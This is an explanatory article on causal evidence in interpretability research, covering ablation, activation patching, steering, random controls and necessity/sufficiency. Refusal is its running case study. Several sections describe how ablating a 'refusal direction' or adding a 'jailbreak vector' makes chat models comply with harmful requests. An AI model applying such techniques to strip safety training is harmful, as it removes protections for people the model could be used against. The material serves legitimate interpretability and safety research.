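# Bidirectional Interventions as a Standard of Evidence in Interpretability

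## How researchers intervene on a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Many of its claims are causal, such as the claim that some part of the network retrieves a fact or makes a language model refuse a request. Researchers support such claims by changing that part while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and alter the variables of a deep learning model exactly, which they cannot do with a brain, an economy or the weather.

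Refusal is a common test case. Chat models decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A researcher can compute a certain vector, add it to the model's internal state, and find that the model now declines harmless requests too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to separate what such an experiment supports from what people tend to conclude. The experiment supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the vector is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The vector might stand in for the usual cause of refusal, or it might trigger refusals through a process the model never uses on its own.

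Researchers can then test the reverse by removing the vector's contribution on requests that the model refuses and checking whether it complies. How much this second result adds to the evidence depends on how the interventions work.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token again and again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens in a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum (leaving out some rescaling):

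h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel and mostly move information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The four small chat models in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) have 28 or 32 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per position. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, a researcher can pick out one contribution and change it alone.

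The rest of this section uses an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). A model gives a high logit to "Rome" after reading "The Colosseum is in" and to "Paris" after reading "The Louvre is in". It computes the city from the landmark somewhere between its first and last layers.

Researchers generally think that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they usually look for larger units. One is a direction, a vector in activation space that they take to represent a concept, such as "this landmark is in Paris". Another is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature.

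### Probes show what is there, not what the model uses

The easiest way to link a direction to a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher could run the model on many prompts about landmarks in Rome and Paris, record the activations at some layer, and train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the city can be decoded from that layer's activations.

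A probe that accurately predicts a concept from a model's activations shows only that the two are correlated. Barez and colleagues list several ways such a probe can mislead: it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept, later layers may never use the information, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Joshi and colleagues describe a further possibility for refusal, in which an earlier layer encodes some other concept that causes both the activations under study and the refusal.

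In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Gemma and OLMo, write stories, and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next. The probes did better on Gemma (a mean precision of 0.754 across event types) than on OLMo (0.701), but the researchers managed to control only OLMo. They pushed each model along the probe's direction for "social" events, which change the relations between characters. In OLMo, a fairly strong push raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and an equal push the other way lowered it by 24. In a smaller pilot with Gemma, strong pushes in both directions lowered the share, and much of the text degenerated. With only two models, the researchers could not say whether the difference came from the model or from their choice of layer and settings.

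*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truthfulness probe down into SAE features and shows that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. Telling them apart required an intervention. Probes are good for proposing candidate features, which then have to be tested by intervening on them.

### Ablation

Ablating a component removes its contribution. A researcher might set the output of one MLP at the token "Colosseum" to zero, then run the later layers as usual. If "Rome" is no longer the model's top prediction, the MLP mattered for this prompt.

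Blanking out is less simple than it sounds. As Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, observes, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the researcher has to write something in its place. There are three common choices:

- *Zero ablation* writes zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it a neutral one.
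- *Mean ablation* writes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, for instance many sentences about landmarks.
- *Resample ablation* writes the value that the component had on a different input, such as "The Louvre is in".

To compare zero ablation with mean ablation, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that writes the same thing on every prompt can therefore look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation.

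How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the experiment. Oskin took the components that seemed to carry a prediction in a model of GPT-2's size and replaced them. The prediction changed in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Oskin then kept only those components and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The results differ because much of what a model's components write works against the token the model ends up predicting. Zeros remove that opposition too, which makes the remaining components seem more sufficient than they are.

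Researchers can also ablate a direction in place of a whole component. With v a direction of length one, directional ablation computes

h' = h − (h · v) v

where h · v measures how much of v the activation contains. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. If v separated Parisian landmarks from Roman ones, this operation would erase that difference and leave alone, for example, whatever part of the activation records that the sentence is in English.

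### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Following Heimersheim and Nanda, the procedure for the running example is:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the one respect of interest, here the landmark.
2. Choose which activation to test, such as the output of one MLP.
3. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save that activation. This is the source run.
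4. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite the same activation with the saved value, and let the rest of the computation proceed. This is the destination run.
5. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the unpatched run.
6. Repeat for the other layers or components.

The patched run's output usually falls between those of the two normal runs. If overwriting one MLP's output makes "Paris" more likely than "Rome", that MLP's output contains some information about which landmark the sentence names.

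Patching is appealing because it is more selective than ablation. The activations on "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. An ablation can disturb all of these, while a patch from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts. Patching from other prompts isolates other facts. A patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language. Patching between a prompt for the Colosseum's city and a prompt for its country can locate the part that selects which attribute to recall.

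Activation patching is also called resample ablation. What researchers can learn from a patch depends on whether the activation comes from the run with the behavior (denoising) or the run without it (noising).

### Steering

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The sign of α sets the direction of the change along v, and its size sets the strength. Researchers usually compute v as a difference in means. In the running example, they average the activations over prompts about Parisian landmarks and subtract the average over prompts about Roman ones. Adding v to the activations on "The Colosseum is in" should make "Paris" more likely, and subtracting it should make "Rome" more likely. Researchers compute a refusal vector the same way, from requests the model refuses and requests it grants.

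Patching inserts a value that the model produced on some input, whereas steering adds a vector scaled by α, which can be as large as the researcher likes. The same α can be a small change in one layer and a large one in another, so Raj reports strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Large changes damage the model's output. At the highest strength that Jung and colleagues used on OLMo, 7 of 100 positively steered stories contained no events. Moderate changes can also do damage. Raj selected steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within a set limit, then tried them on a mathematics test that was not among the three. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on average, though only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear drop.

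### Scoring the effect

For a prompt with a definite right answer, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose, with invented numbers, that this difference is +5 on the Colosseum prompt and −5 on the Louvre prompt, and that a patch from the Louvre run lowers it to −1 on the Colosseum run. The patch has covered 6 of the 10 points between the two runs, or 60%.

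Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives because it ignores components that raise every city name's logit equally, and because it fits the way a transformer adds contributions together. Probabilities are more erratic, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can move toward the right answer merely because the wrong answer's logit fell. A patch that does general damage to the model can therefore look like a success, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

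Refusal has no single correct token, so researchers may instead count the share of prompts the model refuses, or have people or another language model grade the text. These scores may disagree with scores based on logits. Raj chose steering settings by their effect on multiple-choice answers, then had a language model grade free-form replies from 0 to 4 without telling it which replies came from a steered model. Unsteered models had a mean refusal score of 2.62. Steering away from refusal lowered the score to 2.25, but steering toward refusal gave 2.51, also slightly below the unsteered score. Raj did not check the grader against human ratings, so grading errors may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, readers need to know how a researcher measured refusal to interpret a claim that a vector "controls refusal."

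### Matched random controls

A strong enough intervention along any direction will change the model's output. A researcher therefore needs a matched random control to attribute the change to one particular direction. This control applies the same intervention, at the same strength, to a randomly chosen direction or component.

To make a random control for a direction, researchers draw each coordinate from a normal distribution, then rescale the vector to the length of the direction being tested. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically around 1/√d in magnitude, so with thousands of dimensions the two are nearly at right angles. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a direction for declining to answer, reports cosines within about 0.02 of zero for Qwen3-4B. Its random directions produced no systematic change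 in how often the model abstained, though this was checked in only one round of generation. A single random vector can have an unusual effect by chance, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and subtracts their effect from that of the steering vector.

Pushing a model in a random direction can also change its output. In the story experiment by Jung and colleagues, a random push of the same strength also lowered the share of social events in OLMo, so some of the 24-point fall under negative steering could be a side effect of disturbing the model at all. The result still stands because positive steering raised the share and negative steering lowered it relative to the random push as well.

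Matching only the length of the control vector is a fairly weak control, because two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. Raj added two stricter controls. One repeats the difference-in-means calculation after randomly swapping which example in each pair is labeled as showing the behavior. The other scales a random direction until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. Across 109 steering settings, the real vectors shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three kinds of control produced shifts near zero.

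Researchers can test components in the same way. Oskin found that a typical prediction depended on about thirteen components. Removing them changed the answer, while removing thirteen at random did not.

With a control in place, a researcher can run an induction test by intervening on inputs where the behavior was absent or rare and checking whether it appears. The researcher can also run a suppression test by intervening on inputs where the behavior was present or common and checking whether it goes away.

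## The bidirectional test, worked through on refusal

A bidirectional test consists of an induction test and a suppression test of the same component and the same behavior. Whether an experiment counts as either depends on how often the model showed the behavior beforehand and on which way the researcher tried to move it. For refusal, there are four combinations:

| | Intervention meant to raise refusal | Intervention meant to lower refusal |
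|---|---|---|
| Refusal absent or rare at baseline (harmless requests) | **Induction test:** does the model start refusing? | Refusal has almost no room to fall. Useful for spotting side effects. |
| Refusal present or common at baseline (harmful requests) | Refusal has almost no room to rise. | **Suppression test:** does the model start complying? |

A component passes if it succeeds in both bold cells. The other two cells are poor substitutes. If a model already refuses 96% of harmful requests, adding a refusal vector can raise that figure by at most 4 percentage points, which would be very weak evidence that the vector can produce refusal where there was none. Trying to lower refusal on harmless requests is a reasonable check for damage, since the model's answers to them should stay the same.

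In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) add directions to induce refusal only on prompts the model normally answers, and ablate them to suppress refusal only on prompts it normally refuses. Induction succeeds if the reply is a coherent refusal, and suppression succeeds if the reply is coherent and not a refusal. The coherence condition matters most for suppression, because without it a model that can only repeat one word would count as a success.

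### Three designs that share the name

Researchers call at least three kinds of experiment bidirectional, and they support different claims.

One design adds a steering vector αv, then subtracts it, and checks that the behavior rises and then falls. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models take on, uses "bidirectional" in this sense for steering along a single SAE feature. It avoids ablation because several features may carry the same information, so the behavior can persist when one is removed. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior known to be tied to it. Steering avoids this problem but tests a different claim. A successful result shows that the behavior moves both ways along the direction. It does not show that the model relies on the direction, since subtracting αv can push an activation to values that the model never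 reaches on its own.

Some sign-flip studies use the same prompts for both signs and report only the gap between the two results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steers Qwen2-7B along a direction for answer correctness, on 617 questions that were not used to find the direction. The strongest positive and strongest negative settings differed by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. This is good evidence that the direction affects the answers. But the gap could come from a rise under positive steering, a fall under negative steering, or both, so it cannot replace separate induction and suppression results.

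Another design pairs ablation, which tests whether the model depends on a direction, with addition, which tests whether pushing along the direction changes what the model does. A direction can pass the addition test and fail the ablation test. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model chooses actions after being told that a good or bad event is coming. Adding a direction for valence (how good or bad things are) changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while each of eight control directions of the same length changed at most 1%. But removing the direction at the same site barely reduced the effect of the announcements. A measure of how much the model's actions differed after good and bad news fell from 0.313 to 0.303, so the model made little use of the direction there.

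The remaining design pairs noising with denoising. For refusal, a researcher would copy an activation from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one (denoising), then copy in the opposite direction (noising). This tests whether the activation carries what distinguishes the two requests. Unlike steering, this design has no strength to tune. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher patched between, and that success one way does not imply success the other.

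### The 2024 refusal study

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the usual example of ablation paired with addition. It covers 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Newer models have long since replaced all of them, but the study's design is simple, and many later studies copy it.

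*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, describes how the team first used activation patching to look for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular heads and neurons that produce refusals. They found a rough outline and learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests activate one feature and that this feature makes the model refuse. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

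To find the feature, the team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each of the template tokens that come between the user's request and the model's reply. For each layer and token position they computed a difference in means, the average over the harmful instructions (μ) minus the average over the harmless ones (ν):

r = μ − ν

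Each layer and position gives its own r, and the team picked one of these candidates per model. Writing r̂ for r rescaled to length one, the suppression test replaces each activation x with

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

This is directional ablation again, in matrix notation: the activation's coordinate along r̂ becomes zero. The team did this at every layer and every token position. The induction test is

x' = x + r

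at every token position, but only at the layer that r came from. Because r keeps its original length, there is no strength to choose. At the layer and position where the team computed r, adding it moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one, since ν + (μ − ν) = μ.

The test prompts were 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering topics such as malware, fraud and physical harm, and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. The team had not used any of these prompts to compute or choose the vector. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". For the harmful instructions, they also used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Using both scores is sensible because a model broken by ablation would stop producing the stock phrases without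 producing harmful replies.

Ablation reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies across the 13 models. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 95% to 1%. Addition made the models refuse harmless instructions. In one example in the preview, Gemma 7B was asked to explain why gamification is important in education. With the vector added, it replied that gamification is inappropriate for education and can be harmful. Replies like this are one reason to wonder whether the direction represents refusal or harm. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

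Suppressing refusal was a newer result than inducing it. The preview calls the induction result unsurprising and cites 2023 work by Zou and colleagues, who had added a harmfulness direction in the model Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had steered refusal in multiple-choice answers, but their steering did not get models to comply in free-form text.

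### One layer against all layers

Addition changed one layer of the model and ablation changed all of them, so the two tests are not exact opposites. They differ because a vector added to the residual stream at layer 12 is still there at layer 20 unless some component cancels it. If the direction were ablated only at layer 12, layer 13 could write it back.

Because of this mismatch, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe different signals. Strictly, the addition experiment shows that a signal along r̂ at the chosen layer is enough to cause refusal, while the ablation experiment shows only that refusal needs a signal along r̂ at some layer. Ordinary refusals could still depend mainly on what another layer writes.

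Subtracting r at the same single layer exactly reverses the addition, and Arditi and colleagues report this experiment in an appendix. On Llama 3 8B, subtraction lowered refusal from 95% to 1%, just as ablation did, so suppressing refusal in that model did not depend on intervening at every layer. This resolves much of the mismatch in the main design, which adds r at one layer but ablates it at all of them.

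Subtraction did more damage to the model's handling of harmless text, though. A made-up example shows the likely reason. Suppose the coordinate along r̂ averages 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, so r has length 4. On a harmful prompt with a coordinate of 5, ablation gives 0 and subtraction gives 1, both close to what the model computes for a harmless prompt. On a harmless prompt with a coordinate of 0.3, ablation gives 0, which is a small change, but subtraction gives −3.7, a value the model may never have produced. Ablation has little effect on harmless prompts only because their coordinates are already near 0, and that may not be true of the directions for other behaviors.

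### Choosing the vector on the test it has to pass

Each model offered many candidates for r. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160. The team scored the candidates on small validation sets of harmful and harmless instructions, using the log-odds that the reply would open with a typical refusal token:

score = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of tokens such as "I", as in "I cannot". The team chose the candidate whose ablation gave the lowest score on harmful instructions. They also required that adding it give a score above zero on harmless instructions, meaning that a refusal was more likely than not. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers and any whose ablation changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions too much.

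So the selected vector had already passed both halves of the test on the validation prompts, though sometimes only narrowly. The vector for Llama 3 70B had an induction score of 0.126, which corresponds to a probability of about 53%.

Testing on new prompts still helps, because it removes the luck that usually makes the best of 160 candidates on a few dozen prompts look better than it is. But it cannot rule out that a candidate has both effects by coincidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one candidate in ten suppresses refusal when ablated, one in ten induces refusal when added, and the two properties are independent. Then one candidate in a hundred has both, and the chance of finding at least one such vector among 130 independent candidates is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. That vector would also pass on new prompts, since both of its effects are real.

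This worry can be overdone. Candidates from neighboring layers resemble each other, so 130 of them amount to far fewer independent tries. And at 73% per model, the chance of succeeding in all 13 models would be under 2%. The most useful evidence comes from the preview, in which the team chose each vector only for how well ablating it suppressed refusal. The chosen vectors also induced refusal. In the invented pool of candidates, a vector chosen this way would have had only a one-in-ten chance of inducing refusal. Induction was therefore a riskier prediction in the preview than in the finished paper, and its success there is better evidence.

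Later studies have added other checks. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction behind capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer, and sets a validation threshold that a direction must pass before ablation. As a control, it also ablates a direction that failed the threshold. If ablating that direction also changed the behavior, the ablation would probably be disturbing the model in some general way.

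*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) runs its ablation experiment twice, on complementary halves of the data, and finds that the halves yield largely the same direction. Ablating it cut the number of replies that "derailed", the response mode under study, from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one run and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23. The random ablation changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 replies each time, so it did disturb the model's output, but it barely changed how many replies derailed. For selection on the scale of the refusal study, a stricter control would put 160 random vectors through the same selection procedure and test the best one, because a single random vector has not had the advantage of being chosen from many.

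### The replication across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the English prompts into 13 other languages and tested newer models on 572 harmful prompts per language. They chose each vector by the effect of ablating it, with a limit on side effects, and did not select for its ability to induce refusal.

The suppression half replicated very well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers ablated a vector computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts. The models complied with around 90% or more of the harmful prompts in every language where they had refused reliably. Ablating a vector from one language suppressed refusal in the others, so the original result is unlikely to have depended on the wording of English requests.

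The induction half is much weaker because the researchers added the vector on harmful prompts. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 complied with fewer than 8% of these prompts in 13 of the 14 languages. Adding the English vector lowered compliance to 0% in most of them, a drop of only a few points. This matches the cell in the table above where refusal has almost no room to rise. Yoruba is the exception, where the vector lowered compliance from 58% to 28%, a sizable but partial effect. The paper describes ablation and addition as symmetric, but these baselines do not support that. A proper induction test would have added the vector on harmless prompts in all 14 languages.

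A smaller experiment in the same paper does start from the right baselines. The researchers averaged the activations on harmful prompts that had slipped past refusal and subtracted the average on prompts that the model had refused. They applied the resulting "jailbreak vector" with both signs in six languages. Subtracting it from prompts that had slipped through should restore refusal, and in Gemma 2 it did so for every prompt in five languages and for 77% in Korean. Adding it to refused prompts should remove refusal, but this worked on only 20% to 36% of them. In Llama 3.1, adding it removed refusal at rates from 21% in Chinese to 100% in Russian. Some of these figures must rest on very few prompts, since Gemma 2 had complied with just 1.4% of the German prompts, or about eight of the 572. Even so, adding the jailbreak vector removed much less refusal in Gemma 2 than ablating the refusal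 vector did.

### Refusals that follow an instruction

Both halves of a bidirectional test must concern the same behavior, and "refusal" may cover more than one behavior. Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared refusals that come from safety training with refusals that the prompt orders, for instance by telling the model to decline every request, even one about nuclear fusion. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using up to five directions at once.

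A single direction was enough both to induce and to suppress safety refusals, which agrees with the 2024 study. Three ways of computing the direction worked on Qwen and two worked on Llama, so a direction that passes the test is not necessarily the only one that does.

The researchers then computed general refusal directions from pairs of replies to harmless questions, one refusing and one answering. Even five of these directions did not control refusal reliably. In Llama, adding them induced refusal, though using more than three helped little, and ablating them failed to suppress refusal in any of the four kinds of prompt tested. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but also made many replies incoherent, which the scoring rule counts as failure. The safety directions did little to stop refusals that the prompt had ordered. The 2024 result therefore applies to refusals of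 harmful requests, and a model can still decline to answer through some mechanism that the ablated direction does not control.

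## Necessity, sufficiency and what patching in each direction measures

Arditi and colleagues called the refusal direction "both necessary and sufficient", using two terms from logic. In logic, A is necessary for B if B never holds without A, and sufficient for B if B holds whenever A does. Water is necessary for human life but not sufficient, because people need other things too. By the traditional definition, being born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives this example and warns that both words are ambiguous and hard to define.

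Read strictly, the claim about refusal means that no prompt could make the model refuse without the direction, and that nothing in the rest of the model could prevent a refusal once the direction was present. Two hundred test prompts cannot show that this holds for every possible input. Ablating the safety directions also did little to stop refusals that follow an instruction, which counts against the claim.

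Interpretability researchers usually use "necessary" and "sufficient" in a weaker sense than the strict logical one. Their claims cover only the prompts tested, with the rest of the model left as it is. Heimersheim and Nanda call activations "necessary to maintain" a behavior if noising them (writing in values from a run without the behavior) removes it. They call activations "sufficient to restore" the behavior if denoising them (writing values from a run with the behavior into a run without it) brings it back.

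The phrase "everything else as it is" holds for components in earlier layers, which keep their values. Later components take the changed residual stream as input, so their outputs can change too. A conclusion about one component therefore depends partly on how later components process the change.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Real components seldom pass on every prompt, so it helps to have versions of the two terms that come in degrees. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work with three such quantities, which Judea Pearl had defined a year earlier. Let X be 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. Write Y₁ for the outcome that would follow if X were set to 1, and Y₀ for the outcome that would follow if X were set to 0. Then:

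- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

PN looks at cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred, and asks how often the outcome would have been absent without the cause. A noising experiment starts from the same kind of case. PS looks at cases with neither, where a denoising experiment starts, and asks how often the cause would have produced the outcome. PNS is the share of all cases in which the outcome follows the cause both ways. The three fit together in one equation:

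PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) · PS

To see how they behave, take 100 invented prompts. With some component switched on, the model refuses 70 of them. With it switched off, the model refuses 20. Those two totals are compatible with very different sets of prompts:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only with the component on | 50 | 70 |
| Refuses either way | 20 | 0 |
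| Refuses neither way | 30 | 10 |
| Refuses only with the component off | 0 | 20 |
| PN | 50/70 = 71% | 70/70 = 100% |
| PS | 50/80 = 63% | 70/80 = 88% |
| PNS | 50% | 70% |

The PN and PS values assume that a coin toss decides whether the component starts on or off, so its starting state is unrelated to whether the model would refuse the prompt with the component on or with it off. In scenario B, every refusal that occurs while the component is on depends on it. In scenario A, 20 of the 70 such refusals would have happened anyway.

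Tian and Pearl prove that the two averages confine PNS to a range:

max(0, P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(Y₁ = 1), P(Y₀ = 0))

Here the range is 50% to 70%, so the two scenarios are its extremes. Narrowing it requires a further assumption. If we assume that the component never has the reverse effect, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the table's fourth row is empty and PNS is exactly 50%. This assumption is plausible for a poison, but less so for a network in which many components counteract each other.

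Their own example uses contrived numbers to show how far an average can mislead. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 people die with a certain drug and 14 of every 1,000 without it. Outside the trial, half the population chooses to take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of those who take it die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who do not. If a man chose to take the drug and died, how likely is it that the drug killed him?

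PN is 100%, although the trial alone suggests (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%. People who avoid the drug are half the population, so their deaths come to 14 per 1,000 of everyone, which is exactly the share that would die without the drug according to the trial. Everyone who would have died without the drug must therefore be among those who avoided it, so every user who died would have lived without it. PS, the chance that the drug would kill a survivor who had not taken it, lies between 0.2% and 3.1%.

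Noising a component might likewise barely change the average over a set of prompts, even if the component determines the outcome on every prompt where the model uses it.

### One prompt against the average

Joshi and colleagues open their case studies with this gap. A typical patching paper shows that intervening on a set of components S changes a model's behavior on average:

E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)]

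The left side is the average probability of an output y, over prompts x, after the researcher has set the activations of S to some chosen value. The right side is the same average without the intervention. Papers then often call S *the* mechanism, which implies that the model needed S. That is a claim about a particular prompt x₀, namely that the output on x₀ would have been different without S:

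y with h_S set to 0, on x₀ ≠ y on x₀

Joshi and colleagues treat this as a counterfactual claim, which requires both a model of what stays fixed in the imagined case and stronger evidence than the average effect of an intervention. They recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step toward meeting these requirements. Neither would show that S is unique, since other components might perform the same function.

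In medicine nobody can close this gap by direct observation, because no patient both takes a drug and does not take it. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, with and without the intervention. If the researcher removes the randomness from how the model picks its tokens, they can observe both outcomes and count how many prompts fall into each row of the table above. The problem with averages is therefore mostly avoidable, since the experiment already produces the individual results and averaging discards them. The researcher still has to choose what to hold fixed, a point Joshi and colleagues stress. The answer for x₀ may change with the replacement value (zeros, a mean, or the activation from another prompt), and no experiment can determine which of these is the correct meaning of "without S".

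*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) records results for each example. It studies vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and the concepts they use to reach an answer. An example passes the necessity test if replacing the selected components disrupts the original answer, and the sufficiency test if restoring them recovers a correct answer. The study reports the share of examples that pass each test and the share that pass both. The joint share adds information because the separate shares do not determine it. If 70% of examples pass each test, the share that pass both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

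### AND, OR and majority gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how a circuit's structure can make noising and denoising give different results, even on a single prompt. Suppose components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. In an AND circuit, C is active only if A and B both carry their clean values, meaning their values on the prompt with the behavior. In an OR circuit, one clean value is enough.

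Noising starts with both inputs clean. Corrupting A alone breaks the AND circuit, but the OR circuit keeps working because B is still clean. Denoising starts with both inputs corrupted. Restoring A alone repairs the OR circuit but not the AND circuit, because B is still corrupted. (The paper's paragraph on the OR circuit has "denoising" where it should have "noising".) Both methods always find C.

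A majority gate, which is active when at least two of its three inputs are clean, is harder on both methods:

| Circuit | Noise one input | Noise two inputs | Denoise one input | Denoise two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two inputs | Behavior breaks | Behavior breaks | No effect | Behavior returns |
| OR of two inputs | No effect | Behavior breaks | Behavior returns | Behavior returns |
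| Majority of three inputs | No effect | Behavior breaks | No effect | Behavior returns |

Suppose a model gives the correct output when at least two of three components are clean, and an incorrect output otherwise. Corrupting one component in a clean run leaves two clean, so the output stays correct, while restoring one in a corrupted run leaves only one clean, so the output stays incorrect. A researcher who patches one component at a time would conclude that none of the three matters, although together they determine the output completely.

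Each input is still a cause in an ordinary sense. In the 1960s, the philosopher John Mackie described causes of this kind as necessary parts of a set of conditions that are together sufficient. His example was a house fire started by a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby, and it was not necessary, because lightning could have started the fire instead. But the conditions that were present were together sufficient, and they would not have been without the short circuit. In the majority gate, A and B are together sufficient, but B alone is not.

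Whether a circuit counts as an AND gate or an OR gate also depends on which behavior the researcher names. If a model refuses only if components A and B both detect harm, the circuit is an AND gate for refusal but an OR gate for compliance, since the model complies if either component fails to detect harm. Noising a refusal is the same experiment as denoising a compliance, so a paper that reports a component as "necessary for refusal" could describe the same result as "sufficient for compliance".

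### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda also give a toy circuit with more than one layer. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by two steps:

1. An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mix of "Nobel" and "Peace" at that position and raises the logit of "Prize".

The corrupted prompts are pairs of random words. Noising finds every part of the circuit: the two word embeddings (the model's initial vectors for each word), the head and the neuron. Corrupting any one of them stops the model from predicting "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head puts "Nobel" in the right place, but the word there is still random, so the neuron does not respond.

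Denoising the neuron succeeds because the restored value comes from a clean run and so already includes the head's contribution. Denoising therefore tends to succeed on late components that combine the outputs of earlier ones, and its success provides little evidence of where those outputs were computed.

Path patching makes this more precise by changing what one component sends to one other component without changing what it sends elsewhere. In the toy circuit, the researcher can bring back "Prize" by restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. To keep "Prize" while corrupting everything else, the researcher must leave three paths clean: those two and the path from the head to the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, while noising finds its parts.

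The choice of corrupted prompt can change whether the same component passes a test. If only the first word is random, as in "banana Peace", restoring the head's output brings back "Prize" because "Peace" was never corrupted, so the head now passes the denoising test it failed before. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploration, because these make denoising more sensitive (it usually finds too little) and noising less sensitive (it usually finds a lot).

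### Sorting edges by combining the two directions

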